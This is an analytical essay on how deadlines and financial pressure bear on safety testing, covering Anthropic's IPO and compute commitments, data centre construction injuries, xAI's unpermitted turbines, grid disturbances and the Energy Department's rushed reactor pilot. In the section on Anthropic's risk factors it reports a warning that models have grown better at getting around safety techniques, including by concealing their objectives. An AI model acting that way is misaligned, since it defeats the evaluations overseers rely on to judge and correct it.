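A developer reserves computing capacity years before it knows how much its customers will want. In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic listed $895.4 billion of commitments for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Zinner explains how Anthropic could leave each contract.

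| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Serious breach, or capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

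Using less computing does not reduce the minimum payments. Even the flexible contract with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, would not lower payments during a six-week delay, because it requires 90 days' notice.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut their use or leave at short notice. Discussing its ability to meet its computing commitments, Anthropic wrote, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

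A rough calculation shows what six more weeks of testing might cost. Anthropic had $69.8 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after 30 September. Spread evenly, that comes to about $8.1 billion for six weeks. But Anthropic owes this money whether or not it launches the model, and most of the machines would go on serving customers and running experiments. The delay wastes only the capacity that has nothing else to do. The other inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration:

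- The new model would have used 20% of the computing.
- Half of that capacity finds no other use during the delay.
- The extra testing has a 1% chance of preventing a serious failure.

The wasted capacity is then worth $8.1 billion × 0.2 × 0.5, or about $0.8 billion. If six more weeks of testing has a 1% chance of preventing a failure, the testing pays for itself when that failure would do more than $80 billion of harm. If the chance is 5%, the threshold falls to $16 billion.

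Those thresholds count harm to everyone. A company that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, would need to foresee a failure causing $800 billion of harm for the same delay to make financial sense. Anthropic warns investors that the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so victims might well bear much of the cost. This conclusion depends less on the fixed bill than on the gap between the harm a company bears and the harm to everyone, which would exist even if Anthropic rented its computers by the hour.

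The calculation leaves out the loss of customers who move to a rival during the delay and stay there, which could easily be the largest cost. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after more than doubling in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals'. He also mentions seasonal demand, so the slowdown is not a clean measure of what a late model costs.

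Anthropic could afford such a delay. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, about 16 times the full six-week bill. The chipmaker Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of rent on its equipment. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so deferring $1 billion of rent for a year costs Anthropic about $93 million. A delay would strain the finances of a developer with small reserves and no such lender much sooner.

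### Which developers have listed

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have been public companies for years. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI, went public in June and raised $75 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public, and Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that investors expected it to list in 2027.

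A company can postpone a planned share listing more easily than it might seem. When Anthropic (2026) submitted its draft in June, it said the filing gave it the option to go public, depending on market conditions and other factors. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, has a standard clause that let the company keep postponing the date the registration took effect. Anthropic could have waited if a safety test had gone badly, though the bankers and many shareholders would have been unhappy.

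The share price still gave Anthropic a strong reason to look healthy that autumn. Parekh reported that some investors had lowered the valuation they were discussing from $2 trillion to between $1.5 trillion and $1.7 trillion as growth slowed. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the expected range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares opened 34% higher the next day (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). A weak or cancelled launch in October could have cost far more than the idle computing in the example above, since each 1% fall in the valuation would have cost the owners $15 billion.

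The completed sale eased one source of pressure. The $81.3 billion would pay for about 14 months of computing at the rate Anthropic owed that autumn.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

The risk factors section of Anthropic's registration statement, which lists what could go wrong, is 94 pages long. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

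The second warning is directly relevant to deadlines. If alignment becomes harder to measure, each new model will need more testing than the last to reach the same confidence, while the computing commitments require revenue to grow quickly. Anthropic has told its shareholders about both pressures.

Risk factors are poor evidence of how a company will behave. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company left out, so its lawyers list as many as they can. But the warnings make it harder for shareholders to claim later that a safety problem surprised them, which gives managers slightly more freedom to announce a delay.

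Mowshowitz read the relevant parts of the filing closely and thought it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic would not slow development unless the rest of the industry did too, its business plan relied on AI speeding up its own research, and it expected to lose to rivals without that speedup.

Anthropic soon acted more cautiously than that. On 30 November, 11 days after trading began, Amodei disclosed the six-week delay to pretraining, which applied only to Anthropic. The listing evidently did not prevent the delay. But Anthropic had already received the money from the share sale by then, so the delay is weaker evidence of what it would have done in the weeks before the sale.

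### Public benefit status and safety committees

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's business took the same legal form in its 2025 restructuring.

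Public benefit corporation status allows directors to delay a release for more testing but does not require them to. If Anthropic's board postpones a profitable model for this reason, Delaware law makes it hard for shareholders to win a case against the directors for neglecting profit. If the board puts profit first, only shareholders can sue, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million bought about 24,000 Anthropic shares. A company can also give up the status, as xAI did in 2024 without announcing it.

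Control of the board matters more. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, helps choose its directors. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will keep control through a special share and can overrule the trust with the employees' support. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but regards it as a general governance body, not one built for AI safety.

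OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, has the more specific power to require safeguards, up to and including halting a release, under the 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. The building authority used a similar power at Berlin's airport, but the committee is inside the organisation it can block. It also relies on OpenAI's staff for evidence, so if they have one week to test a model, the committee will have only one week of results unless it insists on more time.

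*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary published before Anthropic's listing, asked who would keep the authority to slow the next model once the company was public. It defined a governed pause as one that applies to building the next model, starts before release, and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. A federal order in June 2026 that suspended Anthropic's two most powerful models had none of these features. The six-week delay to pretraining has the first two but seems to lack the third, because Amodei described a judgement about standards, not a published rule that required Anthropic to stop. Shareholders who dislike a pause can more easily press managers to change a judgement than a rule.

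### Earnings targets and safety in other industries

Public companies have faced quarterly targets for decades. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives. Around 80% said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that meant a small loss in value. The survey recorded intentions rather than actions, but executives had little reason to exaggerate a habit that makes them look bad.

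In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel matched US workplace injury records with analysts' profit forecasts. They found injury rates roughly 5–15% higher in companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast than in companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. Busy years probably don't explain the difference, because companies that beat their forecasts comfortably should then have had high injury rates too. The higher injury rates also coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. This is good evidence that some managers meet targets at the expense of safety, though companies that land just above a forecast may differ in ways the records don't show.

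Listing shares can change how a company does research. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. He used stock market swings after filing to separate the effect of listing from existing differences between the two groups. The patents of the companies that listed became about 40% less influential, measured by citations, partly because inventors left. Safety researchers could also leave a newly rich AI developer, but patents are only indirect evidence about safety testing.

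The spending cuts in these studies are a poor guide to what AI companies would do. A factory saves a noticeable sum by skipping maintenance, but a testing team costs very little compared with the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An AI company trying to meet a forecast would gain more by launching a model sooner than by cutting its testing team. If a new model raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion at its third-quarter rate, or nearly 5% of the quarter's revenue. That could make the company miss a forecast it would otherwise have narrowly beaten. Several developers now report results to shareholders, so researchers will be able to check whether model launches cluster before the end of a quarter, as drug approvals do before a review deadline, and whether those models cause more problems afterwards.

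## Data centre construction against handover dates

Funding deals that pay out as chips go into service put pressure mainly on the people who build data centres. Builders work towards a handover date, when the customer expects a finished, tested building. Haste could injure workers, leave faults in the building, or harm neighbours by affecting air quality and the power grid.

### What a late handover costs

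In November 2025 IREN, which began as a bitcoin miner, agreed to supply Microsoft with computing from four data centres in Childress, Texas. TechInformed puts the contract at about $9.7 billion over five years. According to IREN's filing, the contract provides for delay credits, which normally reduce the customer's bill, and allows Microsoft to terminate if IREN misses the agreed delivery dates and does not put this right within a set period.

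IREN had also ordered $5.8 billion of chips and other equipment from Dell, due in stages from March 2026, and the parent company guaranteed the order. If a building were late, IREN would be paying for equipment that earned no revenue. IREN delivered the first of the four deployments in August 2026, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026).

Spread evenly, the contract is worth about $9 million a week for each data centre, so an extra week of testing would delay about that much revenue, plus any credits. The cost rises sharply when termination is close. Each data centre's share is about $2.4 billion, so if another week's delay raised the chance of losing it by five percentage points, the expected loss would be about $120 million. The real loss would be smaller, because IREN could rent the chips to someone else, but a test it could afford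 in March may still look far too expensive in June.

Vantage Data Centers' *Wholesale Datacenter Lease* has a more lenient clause for a space due on 1 December 2016, under which each day of delay postpones the start of rent by a day. The largest technology companies often sign leases of 15 to 20 years, but DLA Piper's *Navigating hyperscale lease terms and termination rights* (2025) reports that they increasingly want a right to terminate, partly to manage construction delays. Some tenants used such rights or withdrew from major leases in 2025, leaving developers with empty buildings.

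Facilities Dive reports that by August 2026 landlords were resisting tenants' right to terminate leases over missed milestones, because it makes projects harder to finance. Bondholders also rely on these leases, and Clifford Chance (2026) describes bonds that depend on a "date-certain" lease to a large technology company. If landlords succeed in removing the right to terminate, there should be less pressure in the last weeks before handover, although their aim is to protect their financing rather than the tests.

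A builder may also have waited years for a grid connection, and may have to pay for power it cannot use if the building is late. Google obtained a permit for a data centre at Feluy in Belgium but could not connect it to the high-voltage grid, according to Mobile Europe's *Google data centre in Wallonia hits gridlock*. Parts are also scarce, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that a project with land, permits, power and financing can still miss its milestones for lack of memory chips.

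Many projects miss their dates. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that only 50–60% of planned capacity will come online in the next two years. A handover date is therefore much less fixed than an Olympic opening date, although an electrician on the site has no more power to change it.

### An electrical tester in Belgium

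In March 2026 an electrical tester was about to finish a shift of almost ten hours at Google's data centre site in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium, when a manager asked for two more quick tests. *Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe's Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) uses the pseudonym Sandu Dumitrescu for him. Fetching his protective suit from a locked room would have added 15 minutes, and people were waiting, so he went without it.

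Dumitrescu says managers confirmed that the lines were dead. The lines were live on the second test, and the resulting arc flash (an explosive discharge of electricity through the air) burned 12% of his body. Doctors kept him in an induced coma for five days.

The account comes mainly from Dumitrescu and a colleague who saw the accident, and hospital records confirm the injuries. Belgium's labour inspectorate closed its investigation in October and found no wrongdoing, though Dumitrescu says it never interviewed him. Google said it requires its suppliers to obey labour law and keep working conditions safe.

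Haste is a better explanation for the missing suit than for the live lines. Someone had to isolate the circuit and check that it was dead, and that check either failed or never happened. Dumitrescu also had a week-by-week contract and believed he could lose his job if he refused. Nobody has shown that the handover date made the two tests urgent.

His case was part of a five-month investigation of sites in Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden by Investigate Europe, Tech Policy Press and other media partners. Reporters found serious injuries, unpaid wages and squalid housing. Unions in several countries said they had trouble getting onto sites, so outsiders have few ways to learn how common such accidents are.

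### Injury rates at Stargate and elsewhere

The best-documented American site is Stargate in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are developing with several contractors. Chow (2026), in *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, used workers' accounts, lawsuits and records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. The article describes five injuries in some detail:

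| Date | Injury | Stated or alleged cause | Link to haste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Excavator pins a worker, breaking both thigh bones | OSHA cited poor training; the contractor blamed the worker | None stated |
| About a week later | Glass panels weighing 1,400 pounds break a worker's leg | The employer said its staff were "in a rush" | Direct |
| July 2025 | A pipe jack slips and knocks a worker off a ladder | Unsuitable equipment | None stated |
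| October 2025 | A cement chute hits a delivery driver | Alleged negligence, which the contractor denies | None stated |
| March 2026 | A chain hits a truck driver on the head | The driver alleges understaffing and poor communication | Alleged |

The glass accident is the only one in which the employer itself said haste was involved. The employer responded with training in how to unpack glass, which suggests that inexperience was also a factor.

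OSHA's penalties were small. It withdrew a $5,674 penalty for the excavator accident in a settlement, and reduced the penalty for the ladder accident from $21,000 to $13,000. At the rate in IREN's contract with Microsoft, a data centre earns $13,000 in about 14 minutes. The fines alone give employers little reason to slow down, though lawsuits and higher insurance premiums can cost them much more.

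Oracle told Chow that the site recorded incidents at a rate about 2.5 times lower than the industry norm, but declined to provide the data. The reported accidents don't contradict this. Workers had spent 20 million hours on the first Abilene campus, or about 10,000 years of full-time work. American construction employers report slightly more than two injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so an average site with that many hours would have recorded more than 200. At the rate Oracle claimed, there would be about 90, far more than journalists have described.

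The comparison also depends on what share of its injuries each site records. A 2004 study that Chow cites estimated that official logs missed between 33% and 69% of work-related injuries and illnesses. If employers generally recorded 60% of injuries and Abilene recorded only 24%, the site would appear 2.5 times safer than average even if its true injury rate were average.

Deaths are harder to hide, but a single site has too few for a useful comparison. BriefGlance's *OSHA Alliance Elevates Construction Safety Week's Mission to Cut Fatalities* gives a US construction death rate of 9.2 per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, against 3.3 for all industries. At the construction rate, 20 million hours of work would lead to 0.9 deaths on average, with a 40% chance of none. Police found one worker dead at Abilene in October 2025 and suspected a medical event. DPR, a lead contractor, said the death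 was unrelated to working conditions, but police could not confirm this.

National totals of construction deaths don't help much either, because data centres are a small part of the industry. Construction Owners reports 1,034 construction deaths in the United States in 2024, 41 fewer than in 2023, and McNamara and Daalder give 776 for the European Union. Occupational Health & Safety's *Safe Handoffs* (2026) puts spending on US data centre construction at $85 billion a year in August 2026, which is about 4% of all US construction spending. If data centres had 4% of construction workers and twice the usual death rate, there would be about 40 more deaths a year than at the usual rate, roughly the same as the fall from 2023 to 2024.

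Engineering News-Record's *Data Center Building Boom Brings New Spotlight to Safety* reports that labour shortages and high turnover can weaken a site's safety culture. Marc Hutson of JE Dunn, a large contractor, told the magazine that the pace had increased but that safety remained paramount. Joop's *Grote misstanden bij bouw datacenters*, a Dutch article about the European findings, quotes a broadcaster acknowledging that figures specific to data centres are lacking. The public evidence is therefore too thin to show whether injury or death rates are higher on data centre sites than in other large construction.

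### Five levels of commissioning

Builders commonly divide the tests of a data centre's equipment into five levels, although firms number them slightly differently:

| Level | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Factory tests | The manufacturer runs a generator or electrical cabinet before shipping it, often with the customer watching |
| 2. Installation checks | Inspectors look for transport damage, loose connections and wrong wiring |
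| 3. Start-up | Technicians switch on each machine at the site for the first time |
| 4. Functional tests | Engineers run each system through its normal modes and simulated faults |
| 5. Integrated test | Engineers put a dummy load on the whole building and cut the grid supply |

The order saves time because an engineer can replace a faulty part much more easily at the factory than in a finished building. The integrated test can still reveal faults that every earlier test missed. For example, a generator and a battery may each work on their own, but the battery may run down before the generator is ready to take over. The team then has to correct the settings and repeat at least part of levels 4 and 5.

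If construction runs late, the builder can start testing finished rooms while crews are still working in others. This wasted effort on Crossrail, and in a data centre it can also be dangerous. Occupational Health & Safety describes electrical crews testing switchgear (the equipment that controls and isolates circuits) while mechanical contractors are still at work. A cabinet that was dead for the weeks a pipe fitter worked beside it can be live at the start of the next shift.

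The main protection is to disconnect the circuit, lock the switch and attach a warning tag, so that nobody can restore power while someone is working. Facilities Management Advisor's *Worker Safety Hazards of Data Center Construction* adds that arc flashes can cause severe burns even without contact, so workers exposed to live equipment also need protective clothing. Locks and tags become harder to manage when several contractors share a room and the list of live circuits changes every day. Finishing construction in a room before switching anything on would remove most of this risk, but the project would lose the time that overlapping the two was meant to save.

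Contracts can protect the integrated test. A data centre lease that Equinix filed in 2011 starts only once the commissioning agent confirms by letter that commissioning is complete. Under such a clause, a landlord gains nothing by openly skipping the tests, so the pressure shifts to the agent, who must be willing to withhold the letter. Microsoft's contract with IREN includes a similar acceptance process. These conditions protect the customer's equipment far better than they protect the people installing it, because a building can pass every test even if workers were injured during construction.

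Operators seldom publish commissioning records, so it is hard to say how often they shorten the integrated test. The tenant has a strong reason to object to a shortened test, since a power failure can shut down thousands of expensive chips.

### Gas turbines at Colossus

Colossus, xAI's data centre in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, is stronger evidence of a company putting speed before an approval. In 2024, xAI says, it took 122 days to build the data centre with its first 100,000 chips, and another 92 days to double the number of chips.

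The local grid could not supply enough power that quickly. In the summer of 2024, xAI began running gas turbines mounted on trailers. It applied for an air permit in January 2025, and the Shelby County Health Department approved 15 turbines that July, about a year after the first ones started running.

In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the civil rights organisation NAACP, counted as many as 35 turbines in aerial photographs. Thermal images showed that most were hot. The centre estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

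The company argued that the turbines were temporary and complied with the law. Local officials had accepted that a portable turbine needed no permit if it stayed for less than 364 days. The company also promised pollution controls on its permanent turbines. Air tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but the tests lasted only two days and did not cover ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

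In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule requiring permits for large turbines, even portable and temporary ones. The rule contradicted the local officials' interpretation, but it was general and imposed no penalty on xAI. By then xAI was using the same approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre. Mississippi regulators also treated the turbines as temporary, and later approved a permit for 41. The NAACP sued in federal court in April 2026, alleging that xAI had run turbines at Southaven illegally.

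A permit review serves a similar purpose to a release gate, since someone outside the project checks the likely emissions and sets limits before the equipment runs. In Memphis that review came about a year late, clearly because xAI was hurrying to meet a date it had chosen itself. It needed the turbines only to avoid waiting for the grid. Harm to the neighbours is harder to establish, because two days of air measurements can neither prove nor rule out an effect on health.

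Other developers also use turbines while they wait for a connection, and some hope to use small nuclear reactors later.

### When data centres leave the grid together

A data centre protects its computers by switching to batteries and generators when the grid voltage drops. One data centre can do this safely, but many switching at once can disturb the grid.

On 10 July 2024 a piece of protective equipment failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that the line had six faults in 82 seconds, each causing a brief drop in voltage. Controls at many data centres counted these drops and, after three within a minute, switched the sites to backup power and kept them there. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, as much as a large city might use.

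With too little demand, the grid's frequency and voltage rose. The frequency reached only 60.047 hertz, against a normal 60, and nobody lost power as a result. Operators still had to act to bring the voltage down. They have long planned for a power station failing suddenly, but have planned much less for losing this much demand at once.

The Texas grid operator has calculated that a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand could push the grid's frequency past a safe limit. The first Abilene campus was designed for about 1,200 megawatts, so two campuses of that size disconnecting at once would almost reach that threshold.

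More time for the usual commissioning tests would probably not have prevented the Virginia event. The integrated test checks that a building can leave the grid safely, and the data centres responded as their controls were set to respond. No test covered how hundreds of megawatts of such equipment would respond together. In September 2025 NERC recommended that grid companies study large new loads more carefully before and during their connection. Those studies take time, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to resist them. However, there is no good evidence that haste caused the Virginia event.

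### Stricter owners, prefabrication and insurers

Some builders have imposed stricter rules during the boom. Facilities Management Advisor describes a safety partnership between Holder Construction and OSHA for a data centre in Red Oak, Texas. All of Holder's on-site supervisors had to complete a 30-hour safety course. Holder also selected subcontractors with good safety records through bidding and required a plan for each difficult crane lift. OSHA lists another partnership, dated January 2026, covering a data centre project for Amazon's cloud business.

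Rouget (2026), in *What the data center boom is exposing about construction safety*, says that data centre owners are rewriting safety compliance, but the article is sponsored content. The partnerships are better evidence of what builders have promised, though we would need injury rates from before and after the partnerships began to show that they work.

Outside scrutiny can also change conditions. Romanian workers on a Microsoft project in Sweden won €1.3 million, better pay and new safeguards in a deal with an Irish construction firm. The website that published *Electrocutions, 'mental terror' and withheld wages* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) announced the deal the same day.

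Prefabrication can save time without making crews work faster. A factory can assemble and test a complete electrical room while workers at the site prepare the foundations, so fewer people work at height or beside other trades. But trucks still have to deliver the room, and the driver who injured his head at Abilene was delivering a concrete box full of electrical components. The integrated test also has to wait until all the rooms are in place.

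Insurers pay for the injuries, so they have a financial reason to assess these risks accurately. Snape (2026) reports in *Why insurers are watching the workforce behind AI data center construction* that the industry has largely avoided compromising safety or quality. James Savage of the insurer Zurich was more worried about the number of new workers, who have higher injury rates. His view deserves more weight than a contractor's assurance, although contractors are also his customers.

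### Haste, growth and inexperience

If the industry doubles its working hours and the injury rate stays the same, the number of injuries doubles. One would therefore expect more accident reports during a boom, even if no one were rushing.

A labour shortage can also raise the rate itself. Snape cites an industry estimate that US construction needed 349,000 more workers in 2026 and would need another 456,000 in 2027. Workers in their first year on the job account for 44% of construction injuries, according to BD+C's *Nearly half of all construction injuries involved workers in their first year*, which uses data from the insurer Travelers.

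If first-year workers make up a quarter of the construction workforce, their injury rate is about 2.4 times that of their colleagues. A site where they make up 40% would then have an overall injury rate about 15% higher than average, even if everyone worked at the normal pace.

The effects of the deadline and the shortage are hard to separate completely. A contractor with a flexible date could wait for experienced electricians, while one with a fixed date has to hire beginners or ask its existing crew to work longer. An electrician in Abilene told Chow that he worked 60-hour weeks, which either the deadline or the shortage could explain.

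A better test would track injuries per hour worked each month as a site approached handover. If rushing causes injuries, the rate should rise in the final months, even after adjusting for new workers and for the more dangerous electrical work done late in a project. Sites with postponed handovers would be a useful comparison, because their crews would do the same late work under less pressure. Contractors already log injuries and hours, so owners could require them to publish both.

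## The 4 July 2026 deadline for new nuclear reactors

Some data centre developers hope that small nuclear reactors will eventually spare them the wait for a grid connection. In the summer of 2026, four American companies each started a small test reactor by 4 July, a deadline President Trump had chosen for its symbolism as the 250th anniversary of US independence. No accidents were reported.

Trump set the goal in Executive Order 14301, signed on 23 May 2025 and published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). The order directed the Secretary of Energy to approve at least three reactors in a pilot programme, "with the goal of achieving criticality" in each by 4 July 2026. A reactor is critical when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. The order allowed test reactors at the Department of Energy's own sites two years from a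 complete application, but the pilot programme had just over 13 months from signing.

Only the approvals were compulsory, so a reactor that missed the deadline would not have broken any rule. When the department invited applications, it asked for criticality by 4 July 2026 "or as soon as possible thereafter", according to Power Magazine's *Deadline vs. Deployment*.

### How far AI was the reason

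The order does not mention AI. It mentions data centres once, first in a list of industries that new reactors could supply, which also includes microchip manufacturing, healthcare and desalination. According to the order, the main problem is that overregulation has stopped Americans from building reactors and let other countries take the lead.

Some of the reactor companies focus more on AI than others. Aalo Atomics plans to sell 50-megawatt plants to AI data centres, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Antares Nuclear is aiming at military bases and spacecraft. Amazon, Google and Meta back small reactors as a future source of power for AI.

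Demand from AI therefore helps explain why investors paid for these reactors, but not why the reactors had to start by 4 July. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, conceded in Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* that the date was "certainly for effect" and matched no specific need. Aalo hopes to run its first commercial plant by 2029, so a few months' delay in 2026 would not have left any data centre short of power.

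### Approval by the Department of Energy

Private companies normally need a licence for a reactor from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency that began work in 1975. Congress created it because its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Department of Energy kept the power to approve its own reactors for research and weapons work.

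Executive Order 14301 extended that power to private designs. It classified the new reactors as research as long as they stayed under the department's control and did not produce commercial electricity. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, calls this legal framework dubious in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*. The Breakthrough Institute's *Making DOE's Nuclear Reactor Pilot Program Work* supports the programme but also asks how much control the department needs over a company-owned reactor and who would pay after an accident.

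A company went through several reviews before it could start its reactor:

1. It submitted a preliminary safety analysis. The department had promised to review major safety documents within 45 days.
2. It finished the design and answered the reviewers' comments, and the department decided whether to approve the final analysis.
3. A separate team carried out a readiness review. The team read documents, interviewed staff, watched them demonstrate their work and listed faults for the company to correct, some of them before startup.
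4. During startup, a joint test group signed off each key step.

NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that about 30 experts from the department and a dozen on loan from the NRC reviewed 11 designs. If the work was divided evenly, each design had about four reviewers. In 2025, the Breakthrough Institute warned that many experienced staff had left and that a hiring freeze stopped the department from replacing them.

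The Department of Energy's nuclear clean-up office supplied 17 staff for the readiness reviews, according to the department's *EM Specialists Help DOE Achieve Criticality Milestones for Advanced Reactors* (2026). The NRC's staff also helped, but the commission had no vote. Ted Garrish, who runs the department's nuclear office, described the commission to the Senate as an observer (Exchange Monitor's *Up to 4 pilot reactors to go critical by July*).

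### Which rules changed

Many of the department's safety rules are internal directives, known as orders, which it can rewrite without asking for public comment. It did so in late 2025 and gave the new versions to the companies in the programme. The public learned of them in January 2026 from NPR, which counted more than 750 pages of cuts, about two-thirds of the original text.

| Subject | Earlier requirement | After the rewrite |
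| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiation doses | Keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are within the legal limit | Removed |
| Critical safety systems | Make one engineer responsible for understanding each system | Removed |
| Security | Seven directives with over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages, without the detailed rules on firearms training, emergency drills and guards' working hours |
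| Water supplies | Use the best available technology to limit radioactive discharges | Removed |
| Public sewers | Radioactive discharges prohibited, with a few exceptions | Discharges "should be avoided" |
| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order, without pages of detail on packaging and monitoring |
| Accident investigations | Investigate when a worker's dose passes a set level | A higher level |

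In January 2026 the department also proposed dropping some worker-safety standards for the programme, including those on welding and respiratory protection. The standards are federal regulations, so the department had to publish the proposal.

The number of pages is a poor measure of safety, since a long manual can be repetitive. The department told NPR that it had removed only unnecessary burdens and that its radiation standards had not changed. Kathryn Huff, who led the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, agreed that the rule on low doses was worth reconsidering, because people had sometimes applied it too strictly. But she wanted a public debate about the weaker environmental rules. The change from "prohibited" to "should be avoided" also loosens the requirements.

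How much of this the deadline caused is harder to establish. The department said it had rewritten the orders to speed up its reviews. But the administration wanted lighter nuclear regulation anyway, and on the day it set the deadline it also told the NRC to reconsider the rule on low radiation doses. Some of the cuts, such as shorter rules on waste packaging or guards' hours, mostly save money over years of operation and could hardly have helped anyone start a test reactor by July. The deadline explains the hurry, and perhaps the lack of consultation, better than it explains the choice of which rules to cut.

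By late February the department had posted the orders online, as it told NPR in reply to a Freedom of Information Act request (NPR, *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, 2026).

### The four reactors

| Reactor | Company | Site | Criticality | Power reached by 4 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Zero power |
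| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | Announced 18 June | Zero power at first, then heat on 21 June and electricity on 1 July |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | Zero power |
| Aalo-X test reactor | Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July, at 00:20 | Zero power, with a full-size core |

"Zero power" is a slight exaggeration, because every chain reaction releases some energy. In *America built nuclear power in Idaho first. Now it's doing it again*, an article the Idaho laboratory published in August, Spangler (2026) quotes the laboratory's director, John Wagner, describing Mark-0's output as "essentially no measurable energy". Spangler adds that none of the four reactors was running at full power, and does not say how much electricity Ward 250 produced.

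The result surprised even Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who in November 2025 had expected one or two reactors to meet the deadline. The department had improved its odds by accepting 11 projects when it needed three. If each had an independent 35% chance of being ready, the chance that at least three would be ready was 80%. The projects were not in fact independent, because they shared reviewers. Having 11 projects also meant that the department could tell any one company to wait without giving up its goal.

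Eight of the 11 missed the date. Garrish had told the Senate in the spring that he expected the late ones to reach criticality later in the year. The deadline was therefore much less strict for each company than for the department.

### What a zero-power test leaves out

When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. Engineers describe this chain reaction with a multiplication factor, *k*, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. When *k* is exactly 1, the reactor is critical and its power stays constant, whether at a fraction of a watt or a thousand megawatts. A test that produces almost no heat can therefore meet a goal that specifies only criticality.

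Such a test checks the physics of the core. According to New Atlas, it checks the computer models, fuel arrangement, control rods and early neutron behaviour. The companies also had to obtain fuel, train operators and take a safety case through review, none of which a computer simulation can do.

Engineers learn very little from a zero-power test about heat, which causes most of the danger in a working reactor. They still have to learn how the coolant flows, how materials hold up under heat and radiation, and how the chain reaction responds as the core warms. They also have to show that they can cool the core after shutdown, which a zero-power test can't demonstrate because it leaves almost no heat to remove. A reactor that has run for a long time still produces about 6% of its full heat just after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying. A 10-megawatt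 power plant of the kind Aalo is planning would make roughly 30 megawatts of heat, so its operators would have to remove nearly two megawatts just after shutdown.

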